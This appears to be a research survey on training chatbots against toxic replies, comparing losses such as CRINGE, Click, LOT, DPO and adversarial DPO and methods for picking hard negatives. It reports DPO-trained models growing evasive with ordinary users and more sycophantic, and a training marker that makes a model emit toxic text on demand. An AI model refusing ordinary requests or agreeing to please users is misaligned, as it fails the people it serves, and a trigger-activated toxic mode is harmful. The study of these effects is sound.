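| Word in the bad reply | Probability | Unlikelihood | CRINGE, with its alternative | Click, against "You should talk to that person" | Click, against "That sounds exhausting" |
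|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 (That, 0.20) | 0 | 1.00 |
| should | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 (could, 0.20) | 0 | 0.50 |
| talk | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 (speak, 0.20) | 0 | 0.60 |
| to | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 (with, 0.02) | 0 | 0.05 |
| that | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 (your, 0.40) | 0 | 0.90 |
| idiot | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 (person, 0.25) | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In the last column, Click pushes down the probability of every word, including "You" and "that", so a sequence-level loss alone does not identify the offensive word. Its advantage is that it sets a target only for the probability of the whole reply. Training can meet that target by making "idiot" extremely improbable while the other words keep their probabilities, whereas unlikelihood training penalizes each word separately. Over many pairs, "You should talk to" also appears in safe replies, where the loss raises its probability. Insults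 appear almost only in toxic replies, so the downward pushes on them accumulate.

### Why CRINGE does well in one test and badly in another

In tests by Adolphs and colleagues, a classifier rated 99.9% of replies safe after CRINGE training, against 86.7% after unlikelihood training, but the same classifier had labelled some of the training replies. Results from Perspective, a separate toxicity detector run by Google, suggest that this did not inflate CRINGE's score by much. Perspective passed 77.2% of the original model's replies, 93.8% after unlikelihood training, 97.5% after one round of CRINGE and 99.9% after further rounds.

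*Click* reports a much worse result for CRINGE. Each model wrote 25 replies to every test conversation from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, and the measure is how often at least one reply was toxic. The experiments also include Director, which has an additional output that rates each token as acceptable or not and adjusts the probabilities during generation. All the methods started from a 365-million-parameter BlenderBot. The last column gives the proportion of two-word sequences in the replies that are distinct, which falls when a model repeats itself.

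| Method | Chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 | Two-word diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.084 | 0.49 |
| Director | 0.164 | 0.26 |
| CRINGE | 0.437 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies only | 0.450 | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.453 | 0.42 |

CRINGE and unlikelihood training did about as well here as training that ignored the bad replies. Director did better, but its replies were much more repetitive.

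Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the measure. Suppose every reply had the same independent chance *q* of being toxic. The chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 would be

$$1 - (1-q)^{25}$$

CRINGE's 0.437 corresponds to a *q* of 2.3%, so 97.7% of replies would be safe. Click's 0.084 corresponds to a *q* of 0.35%. These values of *q* are minimums because some conversations provoke toxic replies more easily than others, and when toxic replies cluster, the same chance of at least one implies a higher average. Still, a model can have nearly all its replies pass an ordinary test and do badly when a single failure in 25 counts. Even a model with 99.9% safe replies would produce at least one unsafe reply in up to 2.5% of sets of 25.

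The way the models generated their replies also matters. Adolphs and colleagues used beam search and scored one reply per prompt. Beam search looks for a highly probable reply, so an insult that training has only made unlikely never appears. The models in the Click experiments sampled words at random from the more probable options, so some of the remaining bad replies appear. The Click experiments are therefore a closer test of the risk in deployment.

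The prompts differed too. The toxic Wikipedia comments that Adolphs and colleagues used include plain insults, which a chatbot can answer passably by apologizing and changing the subject. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue contains longer conversations in which people try to lead the chatbot into a mistake. The Click experiments also probably used only one round of CRINGE, since the listed settings include a weight for the loss but no number of rounds.

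It is hard to credit Click's success to its sequence-level loss alone, because Click trained on bad replies that its own model had written, while CRINGE and unlikelihood training apparently used the toxic replies in the dataset. In its original test, CRINGE improved from 94.5% to 99.9% when it also used its own model's replies. A fair comparison of the losses would use the same negatives for all of them. Click had another advantage because the classifier that labelled its training replies also scored the test. That classifier was about 82.1% accurate on the dataset. However, human annotators also judged Click's replies to 100 conversations less toxic than its competitors'.

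### LOT and the use of a toxic model

Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, found another way to avoid lowering the probability of harmless words. Their method, LOT, uses one model fine-tuned on toxic replies and another on safe ones. While a third model learns from the conversations, LOT moves that model's next-token probabilities away from the toxic model's and towards the safe model's.

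LOT measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, *p* and *q*, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The first step is to average them, which gives *m*. The divergence is then the average distance of each from *m*:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{m(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v q(v)\log_2\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

The sums run over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The result is 0 when the two models agree completely and 1 when they have no possible token in common. The full loss is

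$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LOT}} = \xi\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} - \gamma\,D_{\text{JS}}(p, p_{\text{toxic}}) + \lambda\,D_{\text{JS}}(p, p_{\text{safe}})$$

where ξ, γ and λ are weights. The minus sign rewards distance from the toxic model. Because the divergence cannot exceed 1, this reward has a limit, unlike the unlikelihood penalty.

All three models will probably give "to" a probability of about 0.95 after "You should talk". The two divergences are then close to zero, so LOT has little effect on that word. Suppose that at the last position the toxic model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.60 and the safe model gives it 0.01. If we count only two outcomes, "idiot" and any other word, and set γ and λ to 1, the two divergence terms add up to −0.04 when the learning model's probability for "idiot" is 0.20. The sum falls to −0.36 if that probability drops to 0.01. A loss that works token by token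 can therefore concentrate on the offensive word, provided that it has separate information about which words are typical of toxic replies.

Khalatbari and colleagues tested LOT on a small BlenderBot with single-turn conversations from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. LOT's toxicity score was 0.610, compared with 1.163 for a model fine-tuned on clean replies alone and 3.130 for the original model. Removing either of LOT's two divergence terms made it score worse than the model fine-tuned on clean replies. The score was 1.270 without the term that pulls towards the safe model and 1.229 without the term that pushes away from the toxic model. Replacing Jensen-Shannon divergence with the simpler Kullback-Leibler divergence gave 0.656, which suggests that the choice of divergence matters little.

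Human judges also rated LOT safer than a BlenderBot fine-tuned on the whole dataset, by more than three to one. Running the trained model takes no extra compute, because developers can discard the toxic and safe models after training. The comparisons do not include CRINGE or unlikelihood training, and the toxicity scores are on a different scale from Click's, so the results do not show which of these methods is safest.

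### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a way to train chatbots to follow human preferences. The standard method before DPO was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first trained a reward model to predict how much people would like an answer, then trained the chatbot to earn high rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss on pairs of answers can replace both stages.

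Their derivation starts with a person who compares a chosen reply $y_w$ with a rejected reply $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between two options, relates the person's choice to a reward *r* for each reply:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The aim is a chatbot that earns high rewards but stays close to a reference model, usually the same chatbot before this training. A parameter β sets the cost of moving away. The best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by an exponential of the reward, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one:

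$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Solving this equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The constant would be very expensive to compute, since it is a sum over all possible replies. But both replies in a pair answer the same prompt and have the same constant, so it disappears from the difference in rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, and using the model in training, $p_\theta$, in place of the ideal one, gives the loss:

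$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Like Click's loss, this loss compares whole replies, and the five shared words cancel if the pair differs only in "idiot" and "person". At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training lowers the probability of "idiot" from 0.20 to 0.02 and raises that of "person" from 0.25 to 0.40, the loss falls to 0.56 with β at 0.1.

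The gradient contains a weight that depends on how well the model already separates the pair. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.43 in this example. Pairs the model still gets wrong get more weight than pairs it has learned. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model could degenerate without this weight.

Click's margin includes any gap between the two replies' probabilities that existed before training, while DPO counts only the change relative to the reference model. DPO's loss also never reaches exactly zero, so every pair continues to have some effect on training. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two replies, training can reduce the loss while both replies become less probable, which is called likelihood displacement.

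### Adversarial DPO

Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, adapted the method to chatbots that face abusive users. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on ordinary conversations and on 8,000 that ended in an unsafe reply. They added a marker to the unsafe conversations, which taught the model to produce toxic text when the marker was present. The model could then supply its own bad examples, writing two ordinary replies and one toxic reply for each prompt. A larger Llama 2 model labelled the ordinary replies as chosen or rejected.

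The loss adds a second comparison to DPO. Write $y_t$ for the toxic reply and $p_{\text{tox}}$ for the frozen model with the marker:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = -\log\sigma(R_\beta + R_\gamma)$$

$$R_\gamma = \gamma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{tox}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x)}{p_{\text{tox}}(y_t \mid x)}\right)$$

$R_\beta$ is the ordinary DPO comparison between the chosen and rejected replies. $R_\gamma$ has the same form but compares the chosen reply with the toxic one and uses the toxic model as the reference.

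Kim and Lee tested the models on 772 adversarial prompts and on ordinary conversations from the Blended Skill Talk dataset. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was toxic, evasive or coherent.

| Model | Toxic, adversarial | Evasive, adversarial | Coherent, adversarial | Evasive, ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without toxic data | 4.7% | 35.1% | 86.0% | 9.4% |
| The same model after DPO | 0.1% | 56.0% | 91.5% | 23.7% |
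| Fine-tuned with toxic data and marker | 13.3% | 31.7% | 73.8% | 2.2% |
| The same model after DPO | 0.2% | 41.5% | 89.8% | 10.9% |
| The same model after adversarial DPO | 1.2% | 33.9% | 92.6% | 2.7% |

Ordinary DPO was best at removing toxic replies, but it made the chatbot evasive even with friendly users. Adversarial DPO avoided most of this evasiveness but left about nine toxic replies out of 772, compared with one or two for DPO. Kim and Lee attribute the difference to the clearer standard that toxic examples provide. When both replies in a pair are acceptable, choosing between them teaches the model little about safety.

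Another possible explanation comes from the equations. The toxic model favours the toxic reply from the start, so the ordinary model is already ahead in the second comparison. This reduces the weight in the gradient, so adversarial DPO begins with smaller updates. Kim and Lee also chose β separately for each method and trained each model only once. GPT-4's judgements agreed moderately well with human annotators' on 300 replies, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, at most 1) of 0.776.

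Fine-tuning on toxic conversations that carried the marker nearly tripled the share of toxic replies compared with the model trained without such data, even though the test prompts did not contain the marker. Kim and Lee also warn that someone could use the marker to produce toxic text on purpose.

### Which losses developers still use

Of these losses, DPO is the one still used in 2025 and 2026 for post-training, the stage in which developers turn a general text predictor into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes preference tuning as "a stage of contrastive learning". Many of its pairs combine a chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and a rejected answer from a model with 0.6 billion. The idea is that the gap in quality matters more than the quality of either answer, so a chosen answer that is no longer worth imitating can still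 be useful when paired with a worse one.

Other developers use DPO specifically for safety. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the model wrote several answers to each safety-related prompt, and another model graded them from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The developers dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning a preference for length. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using refusals that the model wrote when instructed to refuse, rather than refusals written by people.

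*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) combines DPO with maximum likelihood on the chosen answer, at a weight of 0.2. The likelihood term directly helps keep good answers probable. Click similarly combines a comparison with ordinary language modelling. For harmless prompts, the rejected answer is an unnecessary refusal, so the loss discourages excessive caution as well as dangerous answers.

DPO can fail without any sign in the training figures. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one, the model trained on pairs it had written itself and by the end ranked almost all of them correctly, but it refused none of 16 harmful requests from outside the training data. This can happen because DPO rewards a change in the ratio between the probabilities of two particular replies. A refusal that was extremely improbable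 at first can become thousands of times more probable and still never appear.

A sequence-level loss lets Click concentrate on an insult, but it can also let DPO reinforce any other difference between the chosen and rejected answers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled after DPO. Training on pairs from the large and small models alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs judged by GPT. A greater tendency to agree is a serious side effect in a chatbot that should object to harmful remarks.

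DPO raises the probability of good replies while lowering that of rejected ones, so it is not obvious how much the rejected replies contribute. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) split the gradient into a positive half, from the good replies, and a negative half, from the rejected ones. They took the fully trained model's answers and measured whether each half made those answers more probable at earlier points in training. On prompts like those in training, most of the increase came from the positive half. On related prompts from another dataset, the negative half made the final answers less probable at first and more probable later. The negatives may therefore matter most for how the model handles unfamiliar prompts. The experiments concerned general helpfulness, so this remains a guess for abusive conversations.

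Unlikelihood training is still used in narrower settings, mostly where the token at fault can be identified. In *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, a model translates sentences into a formal language, and the loss penalises only tokens that the grammar forbids. *Pivot-SD* (2026) applies unlikelihood training to a few selected tokens in failed solutions to reasoning problems, because the rest of the solution often contains correct algebra.

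Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, automatically find the tokens to penalize, using a method close to LOT's. They ask a model to write an instruction that would make it reason badly, such as "act as a careless reasoner", then compare its token probabilities with and without the instruction. They penalize a token only if the instruction makes it more probable, and in proportion to the increase. They also replace the unlikelihood term, which has no upper limit, with one that has little effect on tokens with a probability close to 1. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

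The method is not specific to mathematics. If an instruction to be rude raised the probability of "idiot" from 0.20 to 0.60 and left "to" at 0.95, the penalty would have a weight of 0.40 on "idiot" and zero on "to". It would still miss a cruel reply made up entirely of ordinary words, unless the instruction made those words more probable.

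## Hard negatives and where they come from

All of these losses depend on which bad replies go into training. If a model would never give a reply, making that reply less probable changes little. Researchers therefore look for hard negatives, which are bad replies that are hard for a model to distinguish from good ones. They measure this difficulty in different ways, so a reply can be hard by one measure and easy by another.

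### Three measures of hardness

A negative can be close, which means that its embedding is about as similar to the context's embedding as a good reply's is. It can be likely, which means that the model gives it about as much probability as a good reply. Or it can be hard to fault, which means that a careful reader sees little wrong with it. For a context *x*, a good reply $y^+$ and a bad reply $y^-$, the corresponding gaps are

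$$\cos(z_x,z_{y^+})-\cos(z_x,z_{y^-}), \qquad \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}, \qquad r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)$$

Here *r* is a score from human judges or from a model trained to imitate them. A smaller gap means a harder negative. The gaps in similarity and probability change as the dialogue model trains, while the gap in judgement stays the same.

Suppose someone says a shop clerk gave them twenty dollars too much in change and they are going to keep it. The table shows how three replies would probably compare for a chatbot trained on polite conversation.

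| Reply | Close to the context | Likely under the model | Hard to fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a thieving moron." | Fairly | No | No |
| "Lucky you! The shop will never miss it." | Yes | Yes | Fairly |
| "I hope your sister feels better soon." | No | No | Only if the reader ignores relevance |

The polite endorsement of theft is the hardest negative by every measure. It is also a realistic mistake. In tests by Das and Srihari, Cosmo-3B, a chatbot trained partly on ProsocialDialog, answered this remark with "That's a good idea. it's important to be honest with people."

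The loss determines which measure of hardness matters. A triplet loss is zero for the reply about the sister because its embedding is already far from the context's. Click's loss compares probabilities, so an insult that the model hardly ever produces may already be below the margin. Human judgement affects both losses only through the labels. If a classifier labels the endorsement of theft as safe, training can make that reply more probable.

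A negative that is hard for a model can be easy for people. *RANKGEN* (Krishna, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the opening of a text and two possible continuations, the real one and another passage from the same document. On Wikipedia, people chose the real one 91.0% of the time, while GPT2-XL assigned it the higher probability 63.3% of the time. When a trained embedding model was used to select harder passages, GPT2-XL fell to 50.6%, about the same as guessing, but people still scored 90.5%. On books, however, the harder passages lowered people's accuracy from 94.5% to 82.0%.

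### Other conversations and the model's own samples

Replies from other conversations take little effort to use as negatives but are usually too easy to reject. Krishna and colleagues made such negatives harder by filling each batch with passages from a single document, so that the passages shared names and subjects. A dialogue researcher could do something similar with other replies from the same conversation, which would be on topic but answer a different remark.

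Text written by a language model is a different kind of hard negative. It usually follows from the opening but may repeat itself or make things up, and language models assign it high probability. When the alternative was generated text, GPT2-XL ranked the human continuation higher only 26.5% of the time, averaged over books and Wikipedia, which is much worse than chance.

Krishna and colleagues trained RankGen, an embedding model with 1.2 billion parameters, to embed openings close to their real continuations. They used an InfoNCE-style loss and compared versions trained on different negatives. The table shows how often each version ranked the real continuation first for passages from books.

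| Model | Against another passage from the book | Against generated text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, by probability | 72.9% | 21.5% |
| RankGen, trained on other passages | 99.1% | 69.8% |
| RankGen, trained on generated text | 80.2% | 94.7% |
| RankGen, trained on both | 99.1% | 92.0% |

Each kind of negative mainly taught the model to recognise that kind, so a model trained only on insults may not learn to reject a polite endorsement of theft. This is a reason to mix sources of negatives, as Das and Srihari do.

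The more deceptive negatives were less useful when Krishna and colleagues used RankGen to choose the best of 20 generated continuations. They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of machine texts resembles human writing (higher is closer). The average was 77.3 without RankGen, 80.2 with the version trained on generated text, 81.4 with the version trained on other passages, and 82.6 with the version trained on both. RankGen only selects among continuations, so these figures do not show how the negatives would affect a model that learns to write from them.

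For safety training, the obvious source of hard negatives is the model that needs correcting. Its bad replies are likely under the model because they are sampled from it, and new samples reflect what it has learned since. The samples still need labels, because most of them are acceptable. *Click* samples 20 replies for each prompt and gets at most five pairs from them.

Sampling a chatbot's replies to find bad ones becomes inefficient when bad replies are rare. If a chatbot gives an unsocial reply once in a thousand conversations, 20 samples contain at least one such reply only about 2% of the time. Adversarial prompts raise the rate, but they do not show how the chatbot fails in casual conversation. Adversarial DPO avoids the shortage by using a marker that makes the model write toxic replies on demand. Another solution is to train a separate model to write them.

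### A model that writes unsocial replies

Das and Srihari fine-tuned a T5 model on the most severe answers in the Moral Integrity Corpus. (They give the cut-off as a severity above 5, but the corpus's scale ends at 5, so they probably mean the top rating.) The model learns to write an unsocial reply from a context and a rule of thumb, and it stays fixed while the chatbot trains.

The generator writes more candidates than training needs. The selection works as follows:

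1. Das and Srihari draw 100 utterances at random from those that ProsocialDialog labels as needing intervention.
2. They sort these into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups texts with similar embeddings. They use eight clusters when training on ProsocialDialog and five when training on casual conversations.
3. They average the embeddings in each cluster.
4. They compute each candidate's cosine similarity to every cluster average, take the mean of these similarities, and keep the candidates with the highest means.

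With $e_i$ for the average embedding of cluster *i*, *m* for the number of clusters and *c* for the candidate's embedding, the score is

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(e_i,c) = \frac{c}{\lVert c\rVert}\cdot\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{e_i}{\lVert e_i\rVert}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is a single vector that is the same for every candidate. The clusters therefore do little except give small groups of utterances as much weight as large ones, and they don't make the selection more varied. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to one of eight clusters and 0.1 to the others scores 0.2, so it ranks below a vaguer candidate with a similarity of 0.3 to all eight, which scores 0.3.

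This procedure selects typical unsocial text rather than difficult text. The score uses embeddings from the generator's own encoder. It does not use the context or the model being trained, so a sentence can score well even if it is unrelated to the conversation or the chatbot would never say it.

The choice of examples adds another bias. The "needs intervention" label is meant for emergencies in a user's remark, not for bad replies. Selecting by this label might therefore favor a sentence about violence over the polite endorsement of keeping the change, which would be a harder negative. The generator was also trained on answers to AskReddit questions, which may not sound like replies in casual conversation.

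The generated replies are still useful, since the final model gave more unsocial replies when Das and Srihari trained it without them. They are pooled with the chatbot's own samples and, in the second stage of training, with replies from other conversations. The small models use at most 12 negatives and the large ones at most 8. Das and Srihari chose not to collect more harmful text for the generator for ethical reasons, and they note that the quality of its replies depends on the existing data.

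### When harder negatives help

The standard theory of hard negatives measures difficulty by closeness. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, start from two principles. A negative should truly belong to a different class from the example, and the most useful negatives are those that the model currently places near it. In dialogue, the example is the context and the different class consists of unacceptable replies. If $p(y)$ is the ordinary distribution of replies and $u(x,y)$ is the similarity between context and reply after temperature scaling, they would draw negatives from

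$$q_\beta(y) \propto p(y)\,\exp\big(\beta\,u(x,y)\big)$$

With β at 0, all replies keep their ordinary chances. As β grows, the draw concentrates on the closest ones. Drawing a new set of negatives for every context would complicate training, so Robinson and colleagues keep the ordinary batch and change the weights in InfoNCE instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{u^+}}{e^{u^+}+\sum_k w_k e^{u_k}}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{\beta u_k}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j e^{\beta u_j}}$$

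Here $u^+$ belongs to the good reply and $u_k$ to the *k*-th of *N* negatives. If two negatives have cosines of 0.55 and 0.10 and the temperature is 0.5, the closer one supplies 71% of the negatives' total in the denominator under ordinary InfoNCE, 86% when β is 1, and 94% when β is 2. Raising β affects the negatives much as lowering the temperature would, but it leaves the good reply's term unchanged.

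These weights serve only the principle of choosing close negatives. To keep acceptable replies from counting as negatives, Robinson and colleagues add a correction. Let *ρ* be the probability that a randomly drawn reply is acceptable. The average of $e^u$ over all replies mixes acceptable and unacceptable ones, so the average over the unacceptable ones alone is

$$A_{\text{bad}} = \frac{A_{\text{all}}-\rho\,A_{\text{acceptable}}}{1-\rho}$$

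where every average uses the weights above. With images, an altered copy of the same picture can stand in for another member of its class. A conversation has no such easy substitute, because a paraphrase of one good reply does not represent all the other good replies.

On the image benchmark STL10, hard negatives with this correction raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points over ordinary contrastive training, and 60 passes through the data matched 400 passes of ordinary training. On two other image benchmarks, the gain was smaller. It was 3 points on CIFAR100 and disappeared on the simpler CIFAR10 when batches were large.

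The results for text were weaker. Robinson and colleagues trained sentence embeddings and tested them on six classification tasks. Their method did at least as well as ordinary training on five, but on TREC, a question-classification task, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 89.2% with β at 1 and to 88.7% with β at 2. Combining hard negatives with the correction caused numerical problems, so they trained the sentence models without the correction.

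Raising β did not always help with images either. But when Robinson and colleagues used the true labels to correct accurately for negatives from the same class, performance kept rising with β until it levelled off. The harm therefore seems to come mostly from examples that should not have been negatives, and the closest replies in a dialogue batch can likewise include acceptable ones.

Very hard negatives can also make training fail even when every label is correct. Schroff and colleagues found that always choosing the closest photograph of another person as the negative could make the network collapse early in training, giving every photograph the same embedding. The triplet loss helps explain why. The loss exceeds the margin when the negative is closer than the positive. When all embeddings are identical, the two similarities are equal and the loss equals the margin, so collapse reduces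 the loss without teaching the network anything.

Schroff and colleagues instead chose semi-hard negatives, which are less similar to the example than the positive is, but by less than the margin:

$$s^+ - m < s^- < s^+$$

For a good reply with a cosine of 0.60 and a margin of 0.1, this includes a bad reply at 0.55. It excludes an unrelated reply at 0.10, which is too easy, and a bad reply at 0.70, which is too hard. Excluding the reply at 0.70 is a drawback for safety because it is the one the model gets most wrong. A developer who leaves it out early in training should bring it back later.

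### Pairing a bad reply with a good one

How hard a bad reply is as a negative depends on the good reply it is paired with. *Click* chooses this partner carefully, pairing each toxic reply with the most probable of the safe replies that the model ranks below it. Suppose a model's six replies to a prompt are numbered from most to least probable, and replies 2, 3 and 5 are toxic. *Click* pairs replies 2 and 3 with reply 4, and reply 5 with reply 6.

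The paper gives two reasons. First, a safe reply that is already more probable than the toxic one doesn't need to be made more probable still. This seems inconsistent with the margin of 20, which requires a very large gap between the two. Second, a safe reply that is far less probable than the toxic one may be clumsy or off topic. The pair would then differ in fluency as well as toxicity, and training would make the clumsy reply more probable.

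The table compares this rule with three alternatives on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the replies, and lower values suggest more fluent text.

| Safe partner for each toxic reply | Chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable one below it | 0.084 | 6.48 |
| Any safe reply, at random | 0.105 | 6.48 |
| A less probable one, apparently at random | 0.105 | 6.87 |
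| The least probable one | 0.200 | 7.37 |

If every reply were equally risky, these chances would correspond to 0.35%, 0.44%, 0.44% and 0.89% of single replies, so the worst pairing would leave more than twice as many toxic replies as the best. But even the worst pairing gives a lower chance than CRINGE's 0.437, so careful pairing explains only part of Click's advantage.

In a second experiment, the model had to continue negative prompts in a positive tone. It succeeded 85.8% of the time with Click's pairing rule, 84.0% with random pairing, and 80.6% with pairing to the least probable reply. Perplexity differed much more, at 57, 82 and 109 respectively. This supports the concern about using clumsy replies in pairs, though random pairing did not hurt fluency in the dialogue test.

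### Hard rejected replies in preference training

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, apply the idea to preference training, with hardness measured by judgement. They argue that sentence embeddings are impractical to obtain for this purpose, so they use a reward model's scores. A rejected reply is hard if its score is close to that of the preferred reply. Each training step draws one rejected reply with probability

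$$q(y_i) = \frac{\exp(\gamma\,r(x,y_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\gamma\,r(x,y_j))}$$

where the sum covers all the rejected replies to the prompt. A positive γ favours the best of them. Zou and colleagues raise γ from −5 to 5 during training, so the model starts with the worst replies and moves on to the hardest. (Robinson and colleagues also tried changing the difficulty during training, but they lowered it.)

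They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between assistant replies, and added 100 generated replies to each prompt. Their main measure is the reward margin, which is how much training raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. For comparison, they trained an ordinary DPO model on the most and least preferred replies.

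| Measure on HH-RLHF | Ordinary DPO | Hard preference sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | 0.349 | 2.723 |
| BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.230 | 0.232 |
| Score from a separate reward model | 0.431 | 0.430 |

Although the margin was much larger, the two automatic scores for reply quality barely changed. People rated the replies slightly higher, at 3.93 out of 5 against 3.82, but on only 30 prompts. A Qwen model used as a judge preferred the new method in 58.7% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and ordinary DPO in 13.6%, with ties in the rest. Zou and colleagues take the larger margin as a sign of fewer harmful replies, but they do not count harmful replies.

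Hardness may not be the whole reason for the larger margin. Their loss multiplies the rejected reply's term by the number of rejected replies, *N*. When a single reply stands in for all of them, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-) - \log N\big)$$

where $r_\theta$ is DPO's reward, which is β times the change in log-probability. This is DPO with an extra margin of log *N*, or about 4.6 for 100 replies. The extra term would widen the gap even if the rejected replies were no harder than usual. The measured margin did grow with the number of replies, from 0.600 with 5 to 2.723 with 100, but a larger set also contains harder replies, so both explanations fit.

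The advantage also depends heavily on the settings. It nearly vanished when Zou and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 0.25, with margins of −0.146 for their method and −0.206 for DPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset, the margins were −5.359 and −5.441. A negative margin means training favoured the rejected reply over the preferred one.

Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, train models with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. As hard negatives, they look for solutions that the model is confident about and that resemble a correct solution but have serious flaws. An automatic checker finds the flaws by testing six things, including whether the steps follow from one another and whether the final answer is right. They report better results on the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks than with randomly chosen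 pairs.

Their weights partly work against this selection, however. Each solution's weight, before normalisation, is

$$w = \text{wrongness} + (1-c) + \frac{\text{perplexity}}{100}$$

where *c* is the model's confidence in the final answer. Take two solutions with a wrongness of 0.6. One with a confidence of 0.9 and a perplexity of 10 gets a weight of 0.8, while one with a confidence of 0.3 and a perplexity of 60 gets 1.9. The selection looks for confident mistakes, but the weights then favour hesitant ones. The method would also be harder to use for dialogue, because no program can check a reply for unkindness as reliably as it can check algebra.

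In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) define hard examples as those a model judges inconsistently. They train a 4-billion-parameter safety classifier that writes its verdict as text, and have it judge every training example three times. If the classifier is right every time, they leave the example out of further training. If it is always wrong, they train it on a correct explanation, because it has produced no correct answer to prefer. If it is right once or twice, they use its correct and incorrect answers as DPO pairs.

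Training on the examples the classifier always got wrong raised the average F1 score from 0.860 to 0.864, and DPO on the examples it got right only some of the time raised it to 0.878. There is no comparison with DPO on randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from how the examples were selected. Three attempts are also a crude test of whether the classifier is reliable on an example. If it is right 90% of the time on an example, it will be right three times in a row 73% of the time, and the example will then be dropped from training. For a chatbot that rarely fails, this would discard most of the prompts that can still produce an unsocial reply.

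## Ranking candidate replies by how bad they are

Bad replies are not all equally bad. If someone says they failed their driving test again, "Third time unlucky, I suppose" is tactless, while "You can drive without a licence, nobody checks" is dangerous. A loss that labels both as negatives gives the model no reason to prefer the tactless one. Das and Srihari rank the candidates instead, and the case for doing so rests on four premises:

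1. Bad replies differ in how bad they are.
2. A yes-or-no label discards the difference.
3. A score can recover it.
4. The score measures what matters, which here is how unkind or harmful a reply is.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the severity ratings in the Moral Integrity Corpus reflect it. The second is true by definition, but the lost information matters only if a model can learn from it.

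Lin, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *The World is Not Binary*, tested this on response selection, in which a model picks the best reply to a conversation from a list. They sorted training replies into three tiers, with the reply a person actually gave at the top, replies from a search engine or a text generator in the middle, and random replies at the bottom. The middle replies were ranked there because they usually fit the conversation better than random ones but worse than the human reply. The loss trained the model to score each tier higher than the one below it by a margin. The table shows how often four selection models put a correct reply first on Douban, a set of Chinese online conversations.

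| Model | Random negatives only | Middle tier added as ordinary negatives | Three ranked tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMN | 39.7% | 41.0% | 44.3% |
| DAM | 42.7% | 42.7% | 46.4% |
| IOI | 44.4% | 44.9% | 45.4% |
| MSN | 47.0% | 47.1% | 47.6% |

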